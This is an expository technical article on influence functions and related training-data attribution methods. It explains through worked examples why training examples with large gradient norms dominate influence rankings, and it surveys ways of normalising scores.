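# Why training examples with large norms dominate influence-function rankings in neural networks and logistic regression

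## What an influence ranking is and how it is computed

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model's loss on one input would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Sorting every training example by its score for a given input produces an influence ranking. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) proposed using these scores to explain why a classifier made a particular prediction. They treat the examples with the largest scores as the ones "responsible" for it. Engineers also use the scores to look for wrong labels and to find where the training data differs from the data a model meets in use.

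### The training loss and its gradient

A model of this kind has a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which one can write as a vector $\theta$. For each training example $z_i$ a loss $\ell(z_i,\theta)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters predicts the example's label. Training searches for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

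$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta).$$

This average is the training loss, and $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters that minimise it.

The gradient of an example's loss is a vector of the loss's rates of change with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length, the gradient norm, is the steepness of the rise. At $\theta^*$ the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, but a single example can still have a large gradient norm if the other gradients cancel its own.

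The dot product compares two gradients by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It equals the product of the two norms and the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is positive when the gradients point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point broadly opposite ways.

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier to which all of this applies. It takes the features $x$ of an input, forms a weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ and converts the sum into a probability $p$ that the label $y$ is 1 rather than 0. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $(p-y)\,x$, the features multiplied by the residual, which is the gap between prediction and label.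 Logistic regression is also relevant to neural networks, because training only the top layer of a neural classifier amounts to fitting a logistic regression on the features that the lower layers compute.

### From one example's weight to a score

The quantity of interest is the leave-one-out effect of a training example $z_i$, which is the change in loss on the test input $z_{\text{test}}$ when the model is retrained without $z_i$. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, count simplicity as the biggest strength of measuring this effect by retraining, since even a layperson can follow the procedure. However, it requires one additional training run per example. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* calculates that a model that takes a day to train on 1,000 examples would need almost three years of retraining.

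Influence functions avoid the cost by changing the weight of the example a little in place of deleting it. Give $z_i$ some additional weight $\varepsilon$ and let the optimum move:

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z_i,\theta).$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the trained model. At $\varepsilon=-1/n$ the added term cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as deleting it. Whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, the gradient of the whole expression must vanish at its minimum:

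$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon=0$. The first term gives the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta^*$, times the rate at which the parameters move. The second gives the example's own gradient, $g_i$. Solving for the movement of the parameters,

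$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+g_i=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}g_i.$$

If $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the test input, the chain rule says that the test loss changes at the rate $-g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i$. Deletion is a step of $-1/n$, the two minus signs cancel, and the leave-one-out effect comes out as approximately $\frac{1}{n}\,g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i$. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every example and cannot alter a ranking. Without it, what remains is the influence score:

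$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i.$$

A positive score means that the loss on the test input would be higher without the training example, so the example helped, and a negative score means that it did harm. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) uses this sign convention, but Koh and Liang differentiate the test loss with respect to added weight on the training example and get the opposite sign, which often confuses readers comparing papers. A ranking normally runs from the most positive score to the most negative, though some authors sort by absolute value, which puts the most helpful and the most harmful examples together at the top.

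*Influential Instances* introduces the subject with a survey of incomes, and this example does the same with invented figures. Five people earn 20, 30, 30, 40 and 130 thousand a year, and a model with a single parameter predicts the same income for everybody. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 50. Each gradient is 50 minus the person's income, which gives 30, 20, 20, 10 and −80, and $H$ equals 1. Take a test person who earns 100, with gradient −50. The top earner's score is $(-50)\times(-80)=4{,}000$, and everyone else's is negative. Dividing by five, the formula predicts that the test loss will rise by 800 if the top earner is removed. When the model is refitted without the top earner, the mean falls to 30 and the loss rises by 1,200. The formula gets the sign of the change right and ranks all five people correctly, but it underestimates the size of the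 change.

That pattern is typical. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) analyse convex models, including logistic regression, in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. They observe that influence functions seem to capture the qualitative effect of dropping a data point but often underestimate its size, especially when the model has many parameters. The formula uses the curvature of the training loss with the example still included. Updating the curvature for the deletion would give the exact new mean in the income example, but it would require a new matrix inverse for every deletion.

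When a model has many parameters, the inverse Hessian gives some gradient directions more weight than others. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If an example's gradient points in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrains, the parameters can move far in that direction with little increase in the loss on the other examples, so the example's score is larger.

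The matrix also takes the most computation, since it has $d^2$ entries for $d$ parameters. Koh and Liang avoid forming it. For each test input, they solve approximately for the vector $H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$, then take its dot product with every training gradient. They checked the result on a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For one misclassified digit, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores, retrained without each one in turn, and found that the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

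A training gradient does not depend on the test input, so one can compute it once and reuse it for every ranking, as *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) does to save work. Only the test gradient changes between rankings.

Using a training example in place of the test input gives the example's self-influence, $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$, which estimates how much the loss on that example would rise if the model had never trained on it. When $H$ is positive definite, meaning that the training loss curves upward in every direction, self-influence is positive for any example with a nonzero gradient. Some authors call it memorisation, because a high value marks an example that the model predicts well only because it saw it in training. In the income survey, the top earner's self-influence is 6,400, and the next highest is 900.

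### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a training loss that is smooth and strictly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, so that $H$ has an inverse and $\theta(\varepsilon)$ is unique. The parameters must be at that lowest point; otherwise the gradients do not cancel and the second equation is false at the start. The change in weight must also be small enough for a straight line to approximate a curve. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters meets the first two conditions. How well the third holds depends on how much weight the example carries, which is very little for one example among 55,000 but a good deal for one income among five.

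Neural networks don't meet the first two conditions. Their training loss has many minima, along with directions in which it is flat or curves downward, so $H$ may have no inverse. Engineers also tend to stop training before the loss has settled. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $H$. Koh and Liang did this with $\lambda=0.01$ for a convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 steps. Later work commonly replaces $H$ with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, a related measure of curvature that never has negative eigenvalues. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) does this and takes its gradients at the final parameters, whether or not they are optimal.

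These repairs slightly change what the score measures. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping is equivalent to penalising the distance between the new parameters and the old ones, so the score describes a model adjusted from its current parameters rather than one retrained from random parameters. They found that influence scores agree well with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer networks.

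Leave-one-out retraining is a less definite target in a network than in logistic regression, because two training runs on identical data can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how the distribution of outcomes over training runs depends on the data. It recovers influence functions as a limiting case without assuming convexity. The formula is thus better justified in deep learning than its textbook derivation suggests, but it then no longer estimates the difference between two particular models.

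### The gradient dot product and TracIn

A cruder score omits the Hessian and keeps only the gradient dot product, $g_{\text{test}}^\top g_i$. Stochastic gradient descent provides a separate justification for this score. A step on training example $i$ with a small learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,g_i$, which to first order lowers the test loss by $\eta\,g_{\text{test}}^\top g_i$. A positive dot product therefore means that training on the example helped with the test input at that step, which agrees with the sign convention above.

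Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a method called TracIn on this observation. In its ideal form, TracIn credits each training example with the whole reduction in test loss over the steps that used it. If each step uses one example, the credits add up exactly to the fall in test loss between the start of training and the end. Following every step is impractical, so the working version, TracInCP, sums dot products over $k$ saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

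$$\text{TracInCP}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\eta_c\;\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_c)^\top\,\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_c).$$

The first-order approximation is reliable. On a small network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in test loss per update. Choosing checkpoints takes more care, because gradients are erratic in the first steps of training and too small to add much late in training.

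TracIn and the influence function measure different things, as duplicates show. If a training set contains two copies of an image, deleting one may change nothing because the model still trains on the other, so the leave-one-out effect is close to zero. TracIn assigns credit to both copies for the training steps they contributed. Garima and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer their method, which is reasonable for tracing where a model's behaviour came from, but it gives the wrong answer for predicting the effect of a deletion.

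Dropping the Hessian can also make harmful training examples look helpful. Koh and Liang tried it on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images cannot be negative. As a result, without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt. With the full formula, many training 7s turned out to be harmful.

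### From robust statistics to explanation

The mathematics of influence functions is decades older than its use on neural networks. Louis Jaeckel introduced the infinitesimal jackknife in 1972, according to the history in *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019). The ordinary jackknife recomputes a statistic with each observation left out in turn, whereas Jaeckel's version changes an observation's weight by a tiny amount. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what he called "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" as a guide to robustness, meaning how far a small contamination of the data can throw off the result. One enormous income, for example, can shift a mean by any amount but barely moves the median. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a bounded influence function suggests local robustness and an unbounded one reveals sensitivity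 to extreme observations. R. Dennis Cook and others extended such diagnostics to regression from 1977 onwards, often on data sets with a couple of dozen rows.

These statisticians treated an observation with great influence as a warning. They wanted to find the point that was distorting the fit, then check it, remove it or choose a method robust to it. Koh and Liang kept the formula and also used it to explain single predictions. Such an explanation should be specific to the prediction, so the training images that explain how a model classifies a photograph of a dog should not be the same ones that explain how it classifies a photograph of a lorry.

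Barshan and colleagues report that influence functions return heavily overlapping sets of training examples for many different inputs, and that these examples tend to be outliers or mislabeled. They illustrate this with a linear classifier for two classes of points in the plane. A single outlier is the most influential training example for every test point in a large region. For each test point outside that region, the most influential example is one of five others, all with high loss.

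TracIn behaves in a similar way. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified examples from their list of training texts that counted against a test example, because these scored strongly for many different test examples and hid any clearer pattern. The problem persists in larger models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) rescales every gradient to the same length before comparing language-model training data, so that outliers with very large gradients cannot dominate.

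In the income survey, the top earner has the largest score in absolute value whoever the test person is, because with one parameter, gradients can differ only in size and sign. A model with thousands of parameters has thousands of directions in which gradients can differ, so one might expect unrelated test inputs to have different top-ranked examples. When the same few odd examples rank highest anyway, they may really shape the model's predictions across unrelated inputs. Alternatively, the estimate may exaggerate their effect, or it may be accurate but measure something other than what the reader wants to know.

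## Why the formula favours examples with large norms

An influence score multiplies the size of a training example's gradient by how well that gradient lines up with the test gradient, so a large enough gradient can make up for poor alignment. The effect depends on how much gradient sizes vary, and in a classifier that fits most of its data, a few examples have gradients hundreds of times larger than the rest.

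### Length and alignment

A positive definite Hessian has an inverse square root $H^{-1/2}$, the symmetric matrix that has the same effect as $H^{-1}$ when applied twice. Multiplying a gradient by this matrix gives a curvature-adjusted gradient $\phi=H^{-1/2}g$, and the influence score becomes an ordinary dot product:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=\phi_{\text{test}}^\top\phi_i=\|\phi_{\text{test}}\|\;\|\phi_i\|\;\cos(\phi_{\text{test}},\phi_i).$$

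The first factor depends on the test input and is the same for every training example, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes for the plain gradient norm, so it does not affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on the training example's adjusted length and the cosine. The cosine changes with the test input, but the adjusted length stays the same. The square of this length is the example's self-influence.

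Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, give a sufficient condition for training example $j$ to rank above training example $i$:

$$\|\phi_i\|<\|\phi_j\|\cos(\phi_{\text{test}},\phi_j).$$

A cosine is never more than 1, so the score of $i$ is at most $\|\phi_{\text{test}}\|\,\|\phi_i\|$. Example $j$ therefore ranks above $i$ whenever $j$'s cosine with the test gradient is greater than $\|\phi_i\|/\|\phi_j\|$, even if $i$ points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient. If $j$'s norm is ten times $i$'s, a cosine above 0.1 is enough, which means any angle below about 84 degrees. At twenty times, the limit is about 87 degrees. This condition is stricter than necessary because $i$ is seldom perfectly aligned with the test gradient. If both cosines are positive, $j$ ranks above $i$ whenever $\|\phi_j\|/\|\phi_i\|$ is greater than the ratio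 of $i$'s cosine to $j$'s.

Barshan and colleagues describe the same geometry in terms of the parameters. Changing an example's weight shifts the parameters along $H^{-1}g_i$, and the score measures how far that shift extends along the test gradient. A long shift extends some way in most directions, so it affects the loss on many inputs, whereas a short shift noticeably affects only inputs whose gradients point almost the same way. The shift contains $H^{-1/2}$ twice, so it is a different vector from $\phi_i$, but its contribution to the score also splits into a length and a cosine.

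The gradient dot product splits in the same way, with the plain gradient norm in place of the adjusted length. In TracIn, the split applies separately at each checkpoint, so an example can rank high because its gradient was large early in training, even if the finished model fits it well.

### How curvature changes the length

The adjusted length can differ a good deal from the gradient norm, because $H^{-1/2}$ divides the gradient's component along each principal direction of the Hessian by the square root of the curvature in that direction. A component becomes ten times longer where the curvature is 0.01 and ten times shorter where it is 100.

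Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, explain why this tends to help outliers. The gradients of typical examples tend to lie along directions of high curvature, while the gradient of an unusual example may point along a nearly flat direction, where the inverse Hessian stretches it. The great majority of directions in deep networks are nearly flat, and Dawid and colleagues cite evidence that the number of steep ones is roughly the number of classes minus one.

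Damping limits the stretching. With Koh and Liang's damping constant of 0.01, a gradient along a completely flat direction becomes ten times longer, and a smaller constant would lengthen it more.

If the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction, self-influence cannot exceed $\|g_i\|^2/\mu$. *DIPBox* (2026), a testing framework for tracking regenerated datasets, uses a bound of this kind to justify measuring gradient norms alone. The bound guarantees that an example with a tiny gradient has little self-influence. It does not guarantee that an example with a large gradient has high self-influence, because a large gradient along high-curvature directions can produce less self-influence than a modest gradient along low-curvature ones.

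### Gradient norms in logistic regression

In logistic regression the gradient is the residual times the input, $(p-y)\,x$, so its norm is $|p-y|\,\|x\|$. The examples with the longest inputs do not necessarily have the largest gradients, because the length of the input also affects the prediction, and on a correctly classified example a longer input makes the residual smaller.

The margin of an example is $\theta^\top x$ if its label is 1 and $-\theta^\top x$ if its label is 0, so a positive margin means a correct classification. To see how the two effects combine, suppose that an input of length $L$ has margin $L$ if the model classifies it correctly and $-L$ if not. Its residual then has size $1/(1+e^{L})$ in the first case and $1/(1+e^{-L})$ in the second.

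| Input length | Gradient norm if correct | Gradient norm if misclassified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 1.76 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 2.86 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 4.97 | 148 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 10.0 | 22,026 |

The ratio is exactly $e^{L}$. For correctly classified examples, the gradient norm peaks at about 0.28, when the input norm is about 1.3, because beyond that point the residual shrinks faster than the input grows. For misclassified examples, the residual is already close to 1, so the gradient norm grows roughly in proportion to the input norm. A large input norm therefore produces a large gradient only when the residual is also large.

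The Hessian does not change the ratio between the gradient lengths of two examples with the same input and opposite labels, because their adjusted gradients, $(p-y)H^{-1/2}x$, differ only in the residual $p-y$. For an input of length 5, the misclassified example's adjusted gradient is 148 times as long as the other's, and its self-influence is about 22,000 times as large.

An example can also have a large residual without being wrong. If a long input points in a direction to which the model gives little weight, $\theta^\top x$ is close to zero and the residual is about one half. For an input of length 5, the gradient norm is then about 2.5, which is about 75 times that of the confidently correct example. High-ranked examples may therefore include unusual inputs with predicted probabilities near one half, as well as mistakes.

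*A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion from robust statistics. It fixes the label at 0 in a model with two features and lets the features grow without limit. The distant points that strongly influence the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit are generally the misclassified ones, which statisticians call bad leverage points.

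### Residual, leverage and Cook's distance

The statisticians who developed regression diagnostics separated the same two ingredients. In linear regression, the leverage of example $i$ is

$$h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the feature vectors. It measures how far the example's features lie from the rest of the data in the units of the fitted model. Leverage does not depend on the example's own label. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters, $d$.

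When the loss is half the squared error, self-influence is $n\,e_i^2\,h_i$, where $e_i$ is the residual and $h_i$ is the leverage. In the income survey everybody has a leverage of one fifth, because the model has one parameter and five people share it equally, so self-influence differs only through the residuals. For the top earner the formula gives $5\times 80^2\times\tfrac15=6{,}400$, as before. *TICDA* (2026), a method for tracing the predictions of models that take a table as input, derives the same product of leverage and squared residual for a penalised linear regression. *Influence Sketching* (2016) states the rule as "Influence = discrepancy × leverage".

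Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure that combines the two. Cook's distance is

$$D_i=\frac{t_i^2}{d}\,\frac{h_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $t_i$ is the residual divided by its standard error. It measures how far the estimated coefficients move when the analyst deletes the example. Cook gives an example of points that reach the same distance for opposite reasons. One has an unremarkable $t_i$ of 1 but a leverage of 0.9, and another has a $t_i$ of 5.2 and a leverage of 0.25. In a model with three parameters and 27 observations, deleting either one would move the coefficients to the edge of their 95% confidence region. Cook would be willing to reject the second as an outlier but not the first, whose label agrees reasonably well with the model.

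Cook also applied the measure to a well-known data set on American employment from 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest $t_i$ and 1962 had the highest leverage, but 1951 had the largest Cook's distance. He remarks that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

The last part of the paper asks how much a deletion changes a single prediction, measured in that prediction's own standard errors. The squared change is

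$$D_i(z)=\rho^2\,d\,D_i,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the fitted value at the new point $z$ and the fitted value at the deleted point. That correlation is the cosine between the two feature vectors after adjustment for curvature. So the formula is the same split into length and alignment, with $d\,D_i$ as the squared length, and measuring in standard errors removes the length of the test point. The change is greatest at the deleted point itself. Cook drew the practical conclusion that if deleting a point hardly changes its own fitted value, the analyst need not check any other prediction.

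Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, extended these tools to logistic regression, whose maximum-likelihood fit he called "extremely sensitive to outlying responses and extreme points in the design space". The leverage now includes a weight $w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$, and the squared residual is divided by the same weight. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics package, gives one of his measures as

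$$\bar C_i=\frac{(y_i-p_i)^2}{w_i}\,\frac{h_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=w_i\,x_i^\top(X^\top WX)^{-1}x_i,$$

where $W$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, show that the influence estimate of an example's effect on its own loss is this expression without the factor $1/(1-h_i)$. For an example of low leverage, self-influence and Pregibon's measure are therefore almost the same apart from a constant.

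The weight makes leverage alone a poor guide in logistic regression. SAS warns that leverage can drop sharply when the predicted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, so an example with low leverage may still lie far from the others. In the table above, an input of length 5 has a weight of 0.0066, compared with 0.25 for an input on which the model is undecided. An analyst looking only for high leverage could miss a confidently misclassified example far from the rest of the data. The weight cancels in the product, which shows the example's large self-influence. Rodríguez, in lecture notes on these models, accordingly treats leverage as potential influence and Cook's distance as actual influence.

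### When a far-out example gets a low score

An example can also be so extreme that its score falls. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) proves this for least squares. As a point moves further out in feature space, its influence score for a coefficient shrinks toward zero in proportion to one over the squared distance.

A line through the origin shows how this happens. Suppose that the existing points lie on a line of slope 1 and that their squared $x$-values add up to 100. Add one more point with label 0 at distance $\lambda$. At $\lambda=10$, the slope falls to 0.5, and the new point has a residual of size 5, a gradient norm of 50 and a leverage of 0.5. The product of squared residual and leverage is 12.5. At $\lambda=100$, the slope is 0.01. The line passes so close to the new point that its residual is 0.99, and although its gradient norm has risen to 99, the product has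 fallen to 0.97. The point has a low score because it almost completely determines the line, even though deleting it would still restore the slope to 1.

Few examples can be in this position when examples far outnumber parameters, because the leverages sum to at most the number of parameters. But the case shows that a high gradient norm does not guarantee a high score, and that a low score does not prove that an example has little effect.

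A small residual can also give an example a low influence score even when the prediction depends strongly on the example's label. In *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) prove that, for squared error and logistic loss, an example's influence on a prediction equals the prediction's sensitivity to the example's label multiplied by the residual. Giving an example slightly more weight has the same effect, to first order, as moving its label further from what the model predicts. If the model fits the example exactly, the residual is zero and so is the influence.

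Geertsema and Geertsema tested the difference between label sensitivities and influence scores on California house prices. The data set covers 20,640 districts and records every median value above \$500,000 as \$500,001, so the 965 most expensive districts share one label. They raised those labels by 20%, refitted a small neural network and compared the shifts in its predictions with the forecasts from each method. The label sensitivities accounted for 99% of the variance in the shifts and the influence scores for 24%. They do not regard this as a flaw in influence functions, which are meant to measure sensitivity to an example's weight, not its label. But well-fitted examples can be missing from the top of an influence ranking even when the prediction depends heavily on their labels. Replacing the Hessian with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix doesn't help, since the identity holds for any invertible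 matrix used in both calculations.

### The last layer of a network

In the top layer of a neural classifier, the input is the representation $f$, the vector of features from the lower layers. With several classes, the residual $r$ is a vector with one entry per class, and the gradient for the weights of class $c$ is $r_c f$. Hanawa and colleagues derive this for ordinary multiclass logistic regression. The last-layer gradient norm is therefore

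$$\|r\|\;\|f\|,$$

the size of the residual times the representation norm. The dot product of two such gradients factors as well, into $(r^\top r')(f^\top f')$.

This factorisation suggests why an example with a large norm so often has a positive cosine with unrelated test inputs, as Hanawa and colleagues' condition requires. Many networks set negative features to zero, so $f^\top f'$ cannot be negative. The residuals of two examples with the same label also have a non-negative dot product, because each residual is negative or zero for the true class and positive or zero for every other class. In such a network, the last-layer gradient of a misclassified training example labelled "dog" therefore has a non-negative dot product with that of every test input labelled "dog". If the example's representation norm is also large, it can rank near the top for many of those inputs. The inverse Hessian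 can reverse some of these signs, as it did for Koh and Liang's handwritten digits.

Dorseuil and colleagues tested how well the last-layer formula identifies the examples whose own loss changes most when a network trains on them. They were studying membership inference attacks, which are attempts to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example. These attacks succeed most easily when the loss on an example depends strongly on whether the model trained on it. They trained 200 models on random halves of each data set and recorded how often the attack succeeded on each example. Then they scored the examples using a single model and checked how many of the 1% most vulnerable to the attack were among the top 5% by score.

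| Data and model | Gradient norm | Loss | Last-layer influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, small convolutional network | 36.8% | 53.7% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-20 | 12.3% | 23.5% | 35.2% |
| California house prices, multilayer network | 22.5% | 52.2% | 75.5% |

A random choice would find 5%. The influence estimate found more of the exposed examples than either the loss or the gradient norm in seven of eight settings. The exception was a language model with only its top layer trained, which Dorseuil and colleagues suspect had learned very little. The raw gradient norm did worse than the loss in all three settings shown here, so it is an unreliable substitute for the curvature-adjusted length. In two of the networks, influence functions computed on all the layers found fewer of the exposed examples than the last-layer version.

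### Why a low loss means a small gradient

The residual also affects the gradient in the lower layers, although the gradient there is not simply the residual times the representation. By the chain rule, the gradient for any parameter is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output, multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the output is the residual, so a residual close to zero shrinks the gradients in every layer.

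Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, state the link between loss and gradient as a theorem. Take a network with a single output $a$ and a loss $\ell(a)$ that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that either decreases throughout or is symmetric about zero. Then

$$\ell(a)<\ell(a')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad|\ell'(a)|<|\ell'(a')|.$$

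Strict convexity means that the slope of the loss increases with $a$. If the loss always falls, as logistic loss does, its slope is negative and rises towards zero, so the curve is flatter at outputs with lower loss. If the loss is symmetric, as squared error is as a function of the prediction error, it is lowest at zero and gets steeper in both directions.

For logistic loss, the size of the residual is exactly $1-e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss. A loss of 0.1 gives a residual of about 0.1, and a loss of 4.6 gives 0.99. The residual can't exceed 1, so an example with a loss of 9 has almost the same output gradient as one with a loss of 4.6. Among badly misclassified examples, the order by length therefore depends mainly on the representation norm and the curvature. Squared error has no such limit, so a single very large label can produce a very large gradient.

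Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the ordering is not perfect with more than two classes. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct label probability 0.5 and one wrong label the other 0.5. The loss is 0.69 and the residual has length 0.71. If the model instead gives the correct label 0.4 and spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the nine wrong labels, the loss rises to 0.92 but the residual shortens to 0.63. The theorem also covers only the output gradient. Two examples with equal losses can have different gradient norms because the network's output is more sensitive to changes in the parameters on one of them.

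They call the consequence a "low-loss penalty", meaning that examples the model predicts confidently get low influence scores. They say that large gradients do have large influences on the model, but they object that the estimators give these gradients too much weight and overlook examples with small gradients, including influential groups of similar examples that together keep the loss on each member low.

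### How often one long gradient ranks first

A two-dimensional calculation shows how much differences in length can affect the ranking. Suppose three training examples have adjusted gradients $a=(1,\,0.1)$, $b=(0.1,\,1)$ and $o=(6,\,5)$. The first two are about one unit long, and $o$ is 7.8 units long. The test gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, and we rank the examples by absolute score.

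Example $o$ ranks first for about 94% of test directions, and $b$ ranks first for the other 6%. The condition of Hanawa and colleagues guarantees that $o$ ranks first for 92% of directions, those where the test gradient is more than about seven degrees away from a right angle to $o$. Example $a$ never ranks first. Even when the test gradient points exactly along $a$, $a$ scores 1.01 and $o$ scores 6.5 (both before dividing by the test gradient's length). If all three examples had the same length, $o$ would rank first for only 22% of directions.

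When the ranking runs from most positive to most negative, $o$ comes first for about 47% of directions and last for another 47%, so it would appear as either the most helpful or the most harmful example for nearly every test input.

In a plane, most test gradients point at least partly along $o$. With thousands of parameters, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but an example with a large norm can still rank first because the other examples are badly aligned with the test gradient too. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.01. An example ten times as long as the others needs a cosine of 0.1 to be certain of ranking first, whatever their directions. But among 10,000 random directions, the best aligned has a cosine of only about 0.04 in absolute value, so the longer example needs only 0.004 to outrank them.

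Suppose 10,000 training examples have adjusted gradients of length 1 in random directions, and one more has an adjusted gradient of length 10. Each score is close to a draw from a bell curve, multiplied by the length of the example's gradient. The example with the longer gradient has the largest absolute score for about 69% of test directions, compared with 0.01% if its gradient had length 1. The figure is about 18% for length 3 and about 84% for length 20. These percentages hardly depend on the number of dimensions, if it is large, because extra dimensions reduce all the cosines alike.

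Both calculations are only illustrations, because real gradients cluster, for example by class, rather than pointing in random directions. This clustering can raise or lower the rank of an example with a large gradient. If the training set contains a close match for the test input, with a cosine of 0.5, an example whose gradient is ten times as long needs a cosine above 0.05 to outrank it, which a random direction in 10,000 dimensions almost never reaches. But if the long gradient lies along a direction that a whole class shares, the example may rank first for most inputs of that class. Finding out which case is more common in trained models requires measurement.

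## Ways of dividing out the norm

An influence score measures how much the test loss changes when a training example's weight changes by a small amount, which is the same for every example. An example with a large gradient moves the whole model further than others do, so it scores high for many inputs. The alternative is to hold the effect on the model equal and let the weight changes differ, which in practice means dividing each score by a measure of the example's size. Researchers have proposed several such measures, which can rank the same examples differently.

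### A cap on the change in the parameters

Barshan and colleagues ask which single training example one should reweight to change the loss on the test input as much as possible. The example's weight may change by any amount $\varepsilon$, provided that the parameters move no further than a small distance $\delta$.

To first order, the parameters move by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_i$ and the test loss changes by $-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})$. The cap is therefore

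$$|\varepsilon|\,\|H^{-1}g_i\|\le\delta.$$

The change in test loss grows in proportion to $|\varepsilon|$, so the best choice is the largest value that the cap allows, $\delta/\|H^{-1}g_i\|$. Substituting it gives

$$\max|\Delta\ell_{\text{test}}|=\delta\,\frac{|\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})|}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|}.$$

Since $\delta$ is the same for every example, it does not affect the ranking. Barshan and colleagues call the fraction $\theta$-relative influence. If an outlier would move the parameters twenty times as far as a typical example, its weight changes by one twentieth as much.

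The numerator is the dot product of $g_{\text{test}}$ and $H^{-1}g_i$, so dividing by the length of the second vector leaves

$$\|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\cos(g_{\text{test}},\,H^{-1}g_i)$$

before taking the absolute value. The ranking now depends only on the angle between the test gradient and the direction in which the training example shifts the parameters.

The income survey has only one parameter, so there are only two directions. Dividing the top earner's score of 4,000 by 80 gives 50, and everybody else's score becomes −50, so the ranking now depends only on the sign. This is correct for the choice that Barshan and colleagues pose, because any of the five people could shift the mean by a given amount if one changed that person's weight enough.

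### A cap on the change in the predictions

Distance between parameter vectors is only a rough measure of how much a model has changed, because a large shift along a flat direction may barely change the predictions, while a small shift along a steep one may change many of them. Barshan and colleagues therefore offer a version that caps the expected squared change in loss. The expectation is taken over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. They show that this is equivalent to capping how far the reweighted model's probability distribution is from the original's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

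The derivation replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix $F$, the average of $g(z)g(z)^\top$ over those inputs and labels. In logistic regression without a penalty, the two matrices are equal because the second derivative of each example's loss, $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, does not depend on the label. In other cases, they are approximately equal if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. Barshan and colleagues found that using either matrix returns similar examples in practice.

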